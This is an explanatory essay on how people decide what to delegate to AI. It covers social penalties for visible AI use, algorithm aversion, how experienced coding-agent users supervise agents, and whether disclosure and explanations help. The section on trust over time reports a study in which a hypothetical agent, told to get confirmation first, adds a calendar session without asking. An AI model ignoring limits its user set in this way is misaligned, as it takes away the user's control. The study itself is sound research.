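Nationality is a poor predictor of any one person's views. A rough calculation from the artificial countries puts the standard deviation of individual fear ratings between 20 and 45 points, several times that of the country averages.

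### Using AI when others can see

People also adjust their use of AI to what others will think. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, measured this among 450 US freelancers he hired through the online marketplace Upwork to categorize blurred images. For each of 50 images, workers chose a category, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then switch to the AI's answer. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time and that a human resources specialist would help decide which 30% of them would be invited back at double the pay.

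For a third of the workers, chosen at random, the specialist saw only how accurate their final answers were. For the others, she also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what she would see and that she had been told to judge only how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI.

| | AI use hidden | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
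| Switched when the AI disagreed with them | 64% | 56% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose AI use was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. The workers were also no better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. When Almog randomly reversed 14% of the switches in the data from the group whose AI use was hidden, accuracy fell by about as much as it had when AI use was visible.

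Almog's model of the decision shows how an expected penalty can make it worthwhile to ignore good advice. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch whenever she is less sure of her own answer than of the AI's. If she expects to lose points for relying on AI, she should switch less often:

*switch if confidence in own answer < AI's accuracy − (penalty for reliance ÷ reward for accuracy)*

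Almog later estimated the penalty by paying 93 of the workers to rate other workers' profiles, with a bonus that depended on how accurate a matched worker turned out to be. Each percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about 1 point, and each percentage point of reliance on AI lowered it by 0.36. With those values, a worker should switch to the AI's answer only when she is less than 49% sure of her own (0.85 − 0.36). If she is 60% sure, she should keep her answer, even though the AI is more likely to be right.

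The raters may have had some reason besides prejudice for the penalty. If two workers end up equally accurate, the one who switched answers less often probably got more right on her own. But the raters were predicting accuracy on a task in which everyone would have the AI's help, so unaided accuracy should have mattered less than it would for most jobs.

Workers seemed to fear looking unsure of themselves. When they chose a quality for Almog to praise in their public feedback, 25.8% of those who expected the feedback to also mention their AI use chose confidence in their own judgement, compared with 11.9% of the hidden group. Reassuring the specialist that all the workers had good records, and telling the workers so, did not change how much they used the AI.

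In the experiment, AI only gave advice and a worker made every final choice. Visibly delegating a whole task to AI might carry a larger or smaller penalty than taking its advice. The experiment still suggests that some people refuse AI for reasons that have little to do with the task. A person who would happily use AI in private may avoid it when her manager is watching, and may also hide her use in surveys. Almog cites a study in which people under-reported their AI use even in a university survey, where little was at stake.

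People can also misjudge what others think. Dong and colleagues asked participants to estimate how afraid most people in their country were. The share of answers that were too high ranged from 51% in China to 64% in Nigeria. The error was small, but people who overestimate others' disapproval of AI may hide their own use and so make the disapproval look stronger.

### American parties change places

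Group attitudes can also change quickly. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. By August 2026, the figures were 44% for Democrats and 56% for Republicans. Confidence among Americans as a whole barely changed and stood at 46%, so the national figure alone does not show the reversal.

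In Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), Democrats' confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell while Republicans' rose. Both parties were exposed to the same AI systems, so improvements in performance can't easily explain the split, but politics may. The Washington Times (2026), reporting a similar split in opinions of AI companies, notes that a new administration had taken office and promoted AI while removing earlier federal oversight. Democrats may therefore have lost confidence partly in the people overseeing the technology.

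The Rutgers researchers recruited a separate online sample each year, with quotas to make it resemble the population, so some of the change could come from differences in who took part or who identified with each party. Those differences alone are unlikely to explain a reversal this large.

The reversal does not show that either party changed its mind about which tasks to delegate. Majorities of both still wanted strict regulation in 2026 (62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans). Fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure without human supervision. Views of particular uses can also change, though. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports that acceptance of AI fell in a Swiss survey repeated after tools such as ChatGPT became popular. The survey offered four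 levels of control, from decisions by humans alone to decisions by AI alone.

### From "people here disapprove" to "this is wrong"

Even if most people in a country disapprove of AI judges, it doesn't follow that using them there would be wrong. That conclusion needs another premise connecting disapproval with wrongness.

The simplest premise, that whatever a society disapproves of is wrong in that society, would mean that a reformer who opposes the majority is always mistaken and that an election could make a practice wrong without changing its effects on anyone. It also leaves unclear which group's opinion would count when two parties in one country disagree.

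A weaker premise is that widespread disapproval is evidence of a moral problem. This premise is more plausible if people understand the practice, have formed their views independently and object for relevant reasons. The fear of AI judges in all 20 countries is better evidence in this respect than the penalty for AI use on Upwork, because it appears under very different legal systems. The evidence is still limited, because few participants can have seen an AI judge at work and many may have been influenced by the same films about dangerous machines.

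Disapproval can also matter because of its effects. If mourners would feel humiliated by a robot leading a funeral, a temple has a good reason not to impose one on them. People from a culture that welcomes robot priests could accept that reason too, because it is based on the mourners' distress. The reason would no longer apply if the mourners stopped minding. Disapproval matters in a different way when it leads a parliament to ban AI judges, because courts then have a duty to obey the law even if the public's fears turn out to be mistaken.

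If Kiss and Rosa-García are right that people can get used to unexplained decisions, high acceptance of AI in a country may only show that its citizens have learned not to expect explanations.

People who disagree about whether to delegate a task to AI sometimes share the same moral principle. A defendant in a country where judges often take bribes may prefer an AI judge, while a defendant in a country with honest courts may prefer a human. Both want a fair trial, and each may be right about which judge is more likely to give them one in their own country.

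## How experience changes what people delegate

In YouGov's poll, people who used AI every day were several times more willing to delegate than people who never used it, but a single poll can't show whether using AI made them more willing. People may give an AI system more to do after watching it work well for months, or take a task back after seeing it make a mistake.

### After a visible mistake

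The best-known experiments on how experience changes delegation predate chatbots. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants played a business school's admissions officer and forecast how well real students had done, as a percentile of their class. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. Participants first saw the results of 15 of the model's forecasts, 15 of their own, both or neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus for ten more students, with $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

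The model forecast more accurately than the participants, though still not well. Its forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen that it was more accurate than they were. The table shows how confident each group was on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What participants had seen | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
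|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own results | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's results | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Participants' confidence in the model clearly fell after they saw it make errors, but their confidence in themselves did not clearly fall after they saw their own. The pattern was similar when people chose between the model and another participant, so pride in their own work can't fully explain it.

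It was reasonable for participants to lose some confidence in a model that missed the target more than four times out of five, but it was a mistake to bet on something worse. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes one possible cause, called the "perfect automation schema". People who expect a machine to be perfect take any error as a sign that it doesn't work, but they blame a person's error on circumstances. Participants may also have hoped to improve with practice and expected the model to stay the same. That would be a weaker reason to avoid today's AI systems, because companies update them often.

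Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Logg and colleagues measured how far each person moved towards it:

*weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)*

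The average was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 on the algorithm's advice, but only to 149 on other people's advice. People also preferred the algorithm's advice when they predicted the popularity of songs and who would find whom attractive.

The two findings are compatible. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in the earlier experiments who had not seen the model's results chose it more often than they chose a human. The experiments also measured different things, since Logg and colleagues' participants took advice but still made the decision themselves, while Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to hand over all ten decisions or none. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up to the 2015 experiments, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even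 slightly, perhaps because keeping some authority made its errors easier to accept.

Experience with a task can affect delegation differently from experience with AI. National security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy. Similarly, someone who has booked her own flights for twenty years may be slower to accept an AI agent's choice than someone who never enjoyed booking flights or became good at it.

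Reviews of many experiments suggest that people neither consistently avoid AI nor consistently prefer it. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a mild average aversion to AI, of 0.21 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a human would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of AI about 56% of the time. They also found that the aversion varied with context, was changing rapidly, and often depended on how researchers had studied it. MIT Sloan summarises another analysis, of more than 160 studies, which found that people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and the task did not call for a personal approach.

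Few of these experiments involved AI that produces open-ended work. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how people react to errors by an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. The 577 American participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. They then said how much they would pay to use it on further diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success.

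| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Expected reward at the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

People bid less after seeing more errors, but their bids fell by only 6 cents, while the expected reward (my addition to the table) fell by 20. They don't seem to have overreacted to mistakes, since they undervalued the reliable tool most. Participants had to write the instructions themselves, so they may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool's. Some may also have disliked the gamble.

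Anthis and colleagues expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more than errors on complex ones, because a tool that fails at easy things seems unpredictable. The average bids were $0.23 and $0.25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### What experienced users of a coding agent do

Bids in an experiment lasting a few minutes can't show what people do after hundreds of sessions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on this, based on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Much of the analysis concerns Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software, which at the time asked users to approve each action unless they had turned on automatic approval.

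People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and stopping.

Anthropic thinks people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. In its view, new users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the data fit its interpretation, since experienced users interrupt more often, which they would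 not do if they had stopped paying attention.

Switching to automatic approval probably does not fully explain the rise in interruptions. Suppose people interrupt at one fixed rate with automatic approval and another with manual approval, and experience changes only how often they choose each. For interruptions to rise from 5% to 9% as automatic approval rises from 20% to 40%, people would have to interrupt 21% of turns with automatic approval and only 1% without it. Such a gap seems unlikely, because in *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of coding sessions from real users, the interruption rate stayed between 3.5% and 5.2% however much of the code people left to the agent. Anthropic's experienced users therefore probably differ in some other way too. They may watch more closely or, as Anthropic suggests, take on harder tasks that need more human input.

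Interruptions are also a rough measure of oversight, since many had little to do with preventing harm. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17% of cases, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Most corrections also come after the agent has finished its turn, and in *SWE-chat*, users pushed back this way after about 46% of prompts. Correcting the agent afterwards often works for code, which a developer can test and change before anyone uses it, but not for actions that are hard to undo.

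*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for Anthropic's reading but also some reason for caution. In its survey of 203 developers who used coding agents, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. But developers who gave agents more autonomy did not compensate with more safeguards, and if anything they looked less closely at the actions they were asked to approve.

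Anthropic also examined agents that other companies had built on its models. It could see only single actions, such as running a command or searching a database, and had Claude judge whether a person was involved in each. Claude judged that there was some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run.

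Anthropic suggests two reasons why people may not watch complex work more closely than simple work: approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. Both percentages are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. Complex tasks are also not necessarily more dangerous. Writing a compiler takes many steps but may harm nobody, while one short command can delete a customer's records.

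### Four explanations for the same curve

The rise from 20% to 40% may mean that users gradually learn to trust their agents, but it could also appear if no individual user had changed her mind.

With experience, people may learn what the agent does well or get better at noticing its mistakes. They may also just get used to it and stop worrying without having learned anything. A user who can spot a bad command at a glance and one who no longer looks would both turn on automatic approval.

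A selection effect is possible because people who like delegating may be more likely to keep using the agent. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always use automatic approval and the other 80 never do. If 10 of the 20 and 15 of the 80 reach 750 sessions, the share of sessions with automatic approval rises from 20% to 40%, even though nobody has changed their habits.

Selection probably has a strong effect on Anthropic's curve, which covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and was published on 18 February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, including weekends, and is unlikely to resemble someone who tried the agent twice and went back to writing their own code. Automatic approval may also help people reach 750 sessions, because an agent that doesn't wait for permission leaves them time to start another task.

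In Wu and colleagues' survey, differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, compared with only 2.1% for differences between activities such as testing and planning. The average could therefore shift considerably depending on which developers remain.

**Better models.** Anthropic released new models between a person's first session and her 750th, so she may give the agent more freedom because it makes fewer mistakes, not because she has become more trusting. The evidence from the agent's longest runs is mixed. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 25 minutes in early October and more than 45 minutes by January. Anthropic notes that the increase was smooth, without the jumps one would expect if each new model had caused it. However, Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reports that the longest runs became shorter when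 the number of users suddenly doubled and longer again when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The dip is consistent with a change in who was using the agent, while the recovery is consistent with better models.

Claude Code asked for approval by default, so people who wanted automatic approval from the first day had to find out how to turn it on. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise may come from these people finding the setting. The company has since made automatic approval the default on most plans, through what it calls auto mode, so later figures may be an even weaker measure of what people would choose.

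These explanations can all be true at once, but different comparisons would separate them.

| Explanation | What changes | Comparison that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | The user's knowledge, skill or habits | The same people early and late, with the same model and settings |
| Selection | Which users remain | First sessions of people who later stayed and people who later left |
| Better models | The agent | Equally experienced people, assigned at random to an old or a new model |
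| Changed settings | The product's default | New users, assigned at random to manual or automatic approval |

Anthropic could use its existing records to check how often people who eventually reached 750 sessions used automatic approval in their first sessions. If they already used it in 40% of those sessions, learning would explain little of the higher rate among experienced users. Starting at 20%, like everyone else, would largely rule out selection, and the increase could then come from learning, better models or late discovery of the setting.

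Comparing new and experienced users on the same day would remove most of the effect of better models, because both groups could use the same one. The comparison would still be affected by selection, since people who keep using AI may differ from those who stop. Following one person over several months avoids that problem, but the model changes during that time. An experiment could address both problems by keeping some volunteers on one model for six months and continuing to survey those who stop using it.

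To find out what experienced users had learned, the researchers could occasionally have the agent propose a harmful action in a safe test environment. If experienced users caught more of these actions than beginners, their looser supervision would reflect skill, but if they caught fewer, it would look more like complacency.

A later Anthropic analysis used a larger dataset of about 400,000 coding sessions from about 235,000 people. That averages fewer than two sessions per person, so the data can be used to compare users but not to track how most of them change.

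### Following trust over time

Some experiments follow people through repeated decisions. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* cites one that gave participants feedback after every decision, to examine how their aversion to an algorithm decreased over time. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants, by contrast, saw a batch of errors and then made one choice they could not revise. Regular feedback gives people a chance to notice that the algorithm keeps outperforming their own judgement, and to start using it.

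An agent can also lose people's trust without making a mistake in the task. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, wrote accounts of an imaginary user's week with an agent and showed them to 30 students and professionals, who rated their trust in the agent on a five-point scale after days 2, 4 and 7. In one account, the user takes a language class and tells the agent to always get her confirmation before adding a review session to her calendar. On day 2 it suggests a time and waits for her answer. On day 4 it adds a session at a free time without asking and then tells her, and nothing goes wrong.

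Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when the agent went from respecting the user's wishes to ignoring them, and rose by 1.27 when it went back to respecting them. In accounts where the agent behaved well, then badly, then well again, average trust fell from 4.43 at the start to 3.43 at the end, even though participants rated the agent's last action as appropriate (4.71).

The participants were reading about somebody else's calendar, and three ratings can't show whether trust would have recovered after a month. A real user who finds the session useful might forgive the agent sooner, or revoke its calendar access that afternoon. Still, the finding matters for people who delegate work but keep approval, because good outcomes may not make up for an agent's ignoring the limits they set.

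People also seem to want an agent to check with them in situations where they have seen it go wrong. In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, 63% of those who had stepped in because an agent used too much time or money wanted it to check in when it used more than they expected, compared with 20% of the others. Experience may make people more selective about what needs their approval. For example, a traveller might stop requiring approval for searches but start requiring it for baggage fees after an agent leaves her suitcase out of a booking.

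Across the population, more use does not reliably bring more trust. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that Americans were using AI more while their views of it became more negative and trust stayed low. Experts at Bentley University, by contrast, discuss signs of growing confidence in AI. One of them, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, thinks this probably has several causes, including first-hand experience, better technology and more examples of good uses. Population trends reflect all of these causes as well as news about jobs, politics and AI companies, so they are poor evidence of how experience changes any one person.

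### From one task to another

A developer who trusts an agent to test her code might next let it answer her email. Whether that is wise depends on how similar the tasks are for the agent, which can be hard for a person to judge. Researchers call the limits of AI's abilities a "jagged frontier" because AI may fail at something people find easy and succeed at something they find hard. Anthis and colleagues cite research showing that people who have seen an AI system do one task often fail to correctly update their predictions of how it will do on another.

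In Wu and colleagues' data, about 28% of the variation in autonomy lies between developers, after adjusting for the small differences between activities. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.28 between the autonomy a developer gives an agent for one activity and for another. Someone who delegates testing freely is therefore somewhat more likely than other developers to delegate planning freely, but there are many exceptions. The data cover only software work, and they don't show that good experience with testing caused anyone to delegate planning.

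Habits from coding may also transfer poorly because work in other fields can be harder to check. A developer can run a program and quickly get fairly reliable feedback on whether it works. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort, and that people there may be slower to move from approving actions to monitoring them. Software accounted for nearly half of the actions in its data from other companies' agents, so the curve for Claude Code may be a poor guide to how patients or bank customers will behave.

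Driverless taxis show how personal experience can mislead even within one task. A passenger quickly learns whether the car brakes smoothly and finds the right entrance, because she can observe this on every ride, but crashes are much rarer. After 100 rides without a crash, she can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a crash risk above about 3% per ride (a rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of rides). A car that crashed on average once in 100 rides would be very dangerous, yet she would have a 37% chance of completing all 100 safely. Her own uneventful rides probably make her feel safe, but she needs the record of the whole fleet to know whether the car is safe.

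The same applies to an agent with access to a bank account. After fifty correct payments, its owner has good evidence about whether it mistypes amounts, but almost none about whether a rare fraudulent invoice would fool it. Experience is most useful for deciding whether to delegate tasks that go wrong often, visibly and with little harm, and least useful for tasks where one failure would be ruinous. In those high-risk tasks, a record without failures may lead people to stop requiring approval too early.

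### Whether experience moves principle objections

Good experience with AI should weaken objections to its performance but not objections of principle. The little evidence available fits this. The developers Wu and colleagues studied had used agents for a median of 12 months, and half used them daily, yet 51% still chose to work without one when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. In experiments by Wenger and colleagues, people who had read a series of sympathetic AI replies still chose a human listener more often than not.

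Experience can show people that they were wrong about why they objected to delegating a task. A man who says that no machine should ever drive his children may discover, after a year of riding in driverless taxis, that he was only worried about crashes. Experience can also create a new objection. A student who has AI write her essays for a term may find that she can no longer organise an argument, and decide to write the next essay herself even though the AI's essays were excellent.

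Studies of users are poorly suited to detecting either change, because people with moral objections tend to avoid AI. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that such people used AI less even a year and a half later, so many of them will never appear in a company's usage data. For a fairer test, researchers could recruit people who object to a particular use, pay a random half of them to try it for several months, and ask everyone before and afterwards whether they would accept it from an AI that outperformed people. Payment might deter those with the firmest principles, so the researchers would also have to report who refused to take part.

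Some uses of AI give the people they affect hardly any chance to learn from experience. A judge might become comfortable with a sentencing system after consulting it a thousand times, but a defendant may encounter it only once and would have to decide whether to accept its role without that experience.

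## How transparency changes what people delegate

People who can't learn about an AI system from experience have to rely on what others tell them about it. Calls for AI to be more transparent can mean at least four different things. A travel company whose AI agent books flights could offer all of them:

- *Disclosure*: the company tells customers that an AI chose their flight.
- *Stated accuracy*: it tells them how often the AI finds the best flight, or how sure the AI is about this one.
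- *Explanation*: it gives reasons for the choice, such as a short layover.
- *Plan or log*: it lists the steps the agent intends to take or has already taken.

Each kind of transparency can change how much people delegate, but it may not help them delegate the right things. For that, they need to accept the AI's work when it is good and reject it when it is not. Most of the experiments measured trust or the acceptance of advice rather than delegation itself. They are still relevant because, in a survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people who trusted an AI agent more also tended to want it to do more of a task.

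### Disclosing that AI was involved

Disclosure mainly affects trust in the person who used the AI. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, who consistently put less trust in people who said they had used AI. In these experiments, students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that he graded with AI, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

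Disclosing AI use may lower readers' opinion of the creator without lowering their opinion of the work. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites an experiment in which an AI label on a text did not change how much readers trusted its quality, but made its creator seem less qualified and less hard-working. In their 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann found that people who disclosed AI use seemed less in line with normal practice in their occupation, less committed and less authentic.

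A designer who expects this reaction has a reason to delegate less to AI, as Almog's freelancers did when a recruiter could see their AI use, or to delegate just as much without disclosing it. Staying quiet is risky, because Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell most when other people exposed someone's hidden AI use. *New article in OBHDP (May 22nd, 2025)*, a notice from the journal that published the experiments, reports that the penalty was present whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so requiring disclosure would not remove it. A requirement could at least stop honest users from losing work to those who hide their AI use.

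The penalty for disclosing AI use is not universal. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reviews research in which disclosure had both positive and negative effects in advertising, and notes that the evidence comes only from American, Dutch and British samples. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes a study of research abstracts in which readers who saw no disclosure speculated about where the text had come from. Disclosure settled these suspicions and made the text seem more trustworthy. If readers come to suspect AI everywhere, the penalty for disclosing it may be smaller than it was in 2025.

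Disclosing AI use does little by itself to help people delegate the right tasks, because it doesn't show whether the AI did the work well. A client who leaves a designer for disclosing AI use may end up with a worse designer. But disclosure can prompt people to check. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, 40 people read news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Both kinds of disclosure made readers check sources more often, but only the detailed one lowered their trust and their willingness to subscribe. A one-line disclosure may therefore be enough to make readers more careful, though the sample was small.

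### Stating how accurate the AI is

People tend to rely on an AI system more when they learn how accurate it is, and less when it conveys uncertainty, according to the research overview in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025). Bigman and Gray's participants, for example, mostly chose a computer over a doctor once they knew the computer succeeded more often.

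To use such a figure well, people also need to know their own accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people difficult visual puzzles and told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Participants got 37.0% of the puzzles right on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers, probably far fewer than if they had accepted every AI answer. They had rated their confidence in their initial answers at 3.66 out of 5, and the more confident they were, the less likely they were to switch. Telling them their own score might have helped more than telling them the AI's, but Cohen and colleagues did not test this.

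An overall figure also can't show which answers are wrong. In a second experiment, the AI was right on six out of ten puzzles, and some participants saw the probability it assigned to each possible answer. They solved 60.5% of the puzzles, compared with 24.6% for people without AI. They corrected 37.5% of the AI's mistakes, while people who saw a written explanation corrected 16.2%. But each group had only 20 people, and the differences between the kinds of AI support were not statistically significant.

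The probabilities might be more useful for deciding in advance which puzzles to delegate. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate it would have been to use the AI's answer whenever its first choice was clearly more probable than its second, and the person's answer otherwise. The result would have been 69.5%, better than either the participants or the AI alone. Because they tested the rule only on answers they had already collected, it might do less well on new puzzles.

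### Explaining a result

Explanations can make people more willing to use AI, though the best-known evidence predates today's chatbots. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) found in five experiments with 2,699 people that participants thought they understood a doctor's decisions better than an algorithm's, but much of their supposed understanding of the doctor's decisions was an illusion.

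In an earlier version of the research, described in a poster by Cadario (2020), participants rated how well they understood the way a doctor or an algorithm examines skin scans for cancer. They then tried to explain the steps and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell more for the doctor than for the algorithm, which suggests that they had overestimated their understanding of the doctor more. People may therefore reject an algorithm as a "black box" while accepting a doctor whose reasoning they couldn't describe either.

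In another experiment reported on the poster, some participants saw a short visual explanation of how the doctor or the algorithm reached a diagnosis. On a seven-point scale, willingness to use the algorithm rose from 4.61 to 5.31, while willingness to use the doctor hardly changed (5.18 to 5.32). The explanation closed the gap between the two in this experiment but only narrowed it in a similar one. Lubars and Tan had found no clear link between needing to understand an AI's reasons and delegating to it, so people's stated need for explanations may not predict how an explanation affects their willingness to delegate.

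Cadario and colleagues also tested two online advertisements for a real skin-cancer app, which appeared 14,013 times in total. One said that the app's algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous, and 3.29% of people clicked on it. The other said that the algorithm checks how similar moles are in shape, size and colour to cancerous ones, and 6.36% clicked. The explanation made people more interested without giving them a better reason to trust the result, because neither advertisement said how often the app was right and an inaccurate app could truthfully have used the same explanation.

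*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help people tell good AI advice from bad. Its 1,626 participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). The researchers chose the examples so that the AI was about as accurate as people working alone.

For beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence level reached 89%. Highlighting the words that most influenced the AI made no clear difference, with accuracy at 88%. In the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because people could easily spot the AI's mistakes there.

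Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the argument for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often, but their overall accuracy did not clearly improve, because those who doubted the AI's answer still had to find the right one.

### When trust rises and results do not

An explanation can persuade people to accept an AI's answers without helping them answer more accurately. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A woman working alone also gets 80% right, and she does equally well on the questions the AI gets right and those it gets wrong. Without explanations, she accepts half of the AI's answers and works out the rest herself. With explanations, she accepts three-quarters of both the right answers and the wrong ones. The last column shows an explanation that instead helps her notice mistakes.

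| | No explanation | Explanation that persuades equally | Explanation that exposes mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers she accepts (of 80) | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong AI answers she accepts (of 20) | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Questions she answers herself | 50 | 25 | 35 |
| Her own answers that are right | 40 | 20 | 28 |
| **Total right** | **80** | **80** | **88** |

In the middle column she delegates 25 more questions and would probably say she trusts the AI more, but she gets no more questions right. This is because she accepts 20 more right answers and 5 more wrong ones from the AI, but gives up 20 right answers of her own.

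The result would be different if she were less accurate than the AI. When an explanation raises acceptance equally for right and wrong answers, the effect on accuracy is:

*change in accuracy = increase in the share delegated × (AI's accuracy − person's accuracy)*

Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time. If an explanation led her to delegate 25 percentage points more of her decisions, her accuracy would rise by 5 points (0.25 × 0.20), even if she were no better at spotting mistakes. If she were more accurate than the AI, the same explanation would lower her accuracy.

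Bansal and colleagues point out that the AI in earlier studies was usually much better than the people it advised, which helps explain why explanations looked so useful. In one study, people working alone identified 51.1% of deceptive hotel reviews correctly, the AI 87.0%, and people working with the AI 74.6%. Anything that made people accept more of the AI's answers would probably have improved their results, even a useless explanation.

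### Newer tests and explanations people can check

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found much the same pattern when 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised the share of correct advice people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. They did not help people catch wrong advice, which participants rejected 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. Accuracy still rose by about 3 percentage points, because the AI was better at the task than most participants. Even the most accurate group was right only 66.9% of the time, so participants in every group would have done better on average by accepting all the advice.

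Some participants also saw two separate conclusions from the AI, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. When the two agreed, people followed correct advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). They treated agreement as confirmation, though Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more accurate when its conclusions agreed. Both conclusions came from the same AI model, so they could share its errors. When the conclusions disagreed, seeing them didn't change people's decisions.

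Explanations can work better when people are able to check them. In a third experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people LSAT questions and an AI that was right 60% of the time.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
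| Explanation written by AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI-written explanations helped in both respects, and only the group that saw them did better than the AI alone. One likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to test an argument about it, so a careful reader can find the faulty step. The visual puzzles in Cohen and colleagues' first experiment are harder to argue about in words. When participants in that experiment saw an explanation after the AI's answer, their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, but their accuracy stayed about the same (49.8% and 48.8%). The size of the benefit on LSAT questions is uncertain because each group had only 20 people. Even the best group left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

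Links to sources also give people something to check. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from an AI. Explanations made people rely more on the answers, whether right or wrong, while sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so. A company that edits its AI's explanations until they read smoothly might therefore remove one of the few clues that an answer is wrong.

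### Showing a plan before the agent acts

The experiment in *Plan-Then-Execute* gives little support for the idea that seeing an agent's plan helps people decide whether to let it start. Its 248 participants saw an agent's plans for six tasks and said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The plans were sound for three tasks and flawed for the other three.

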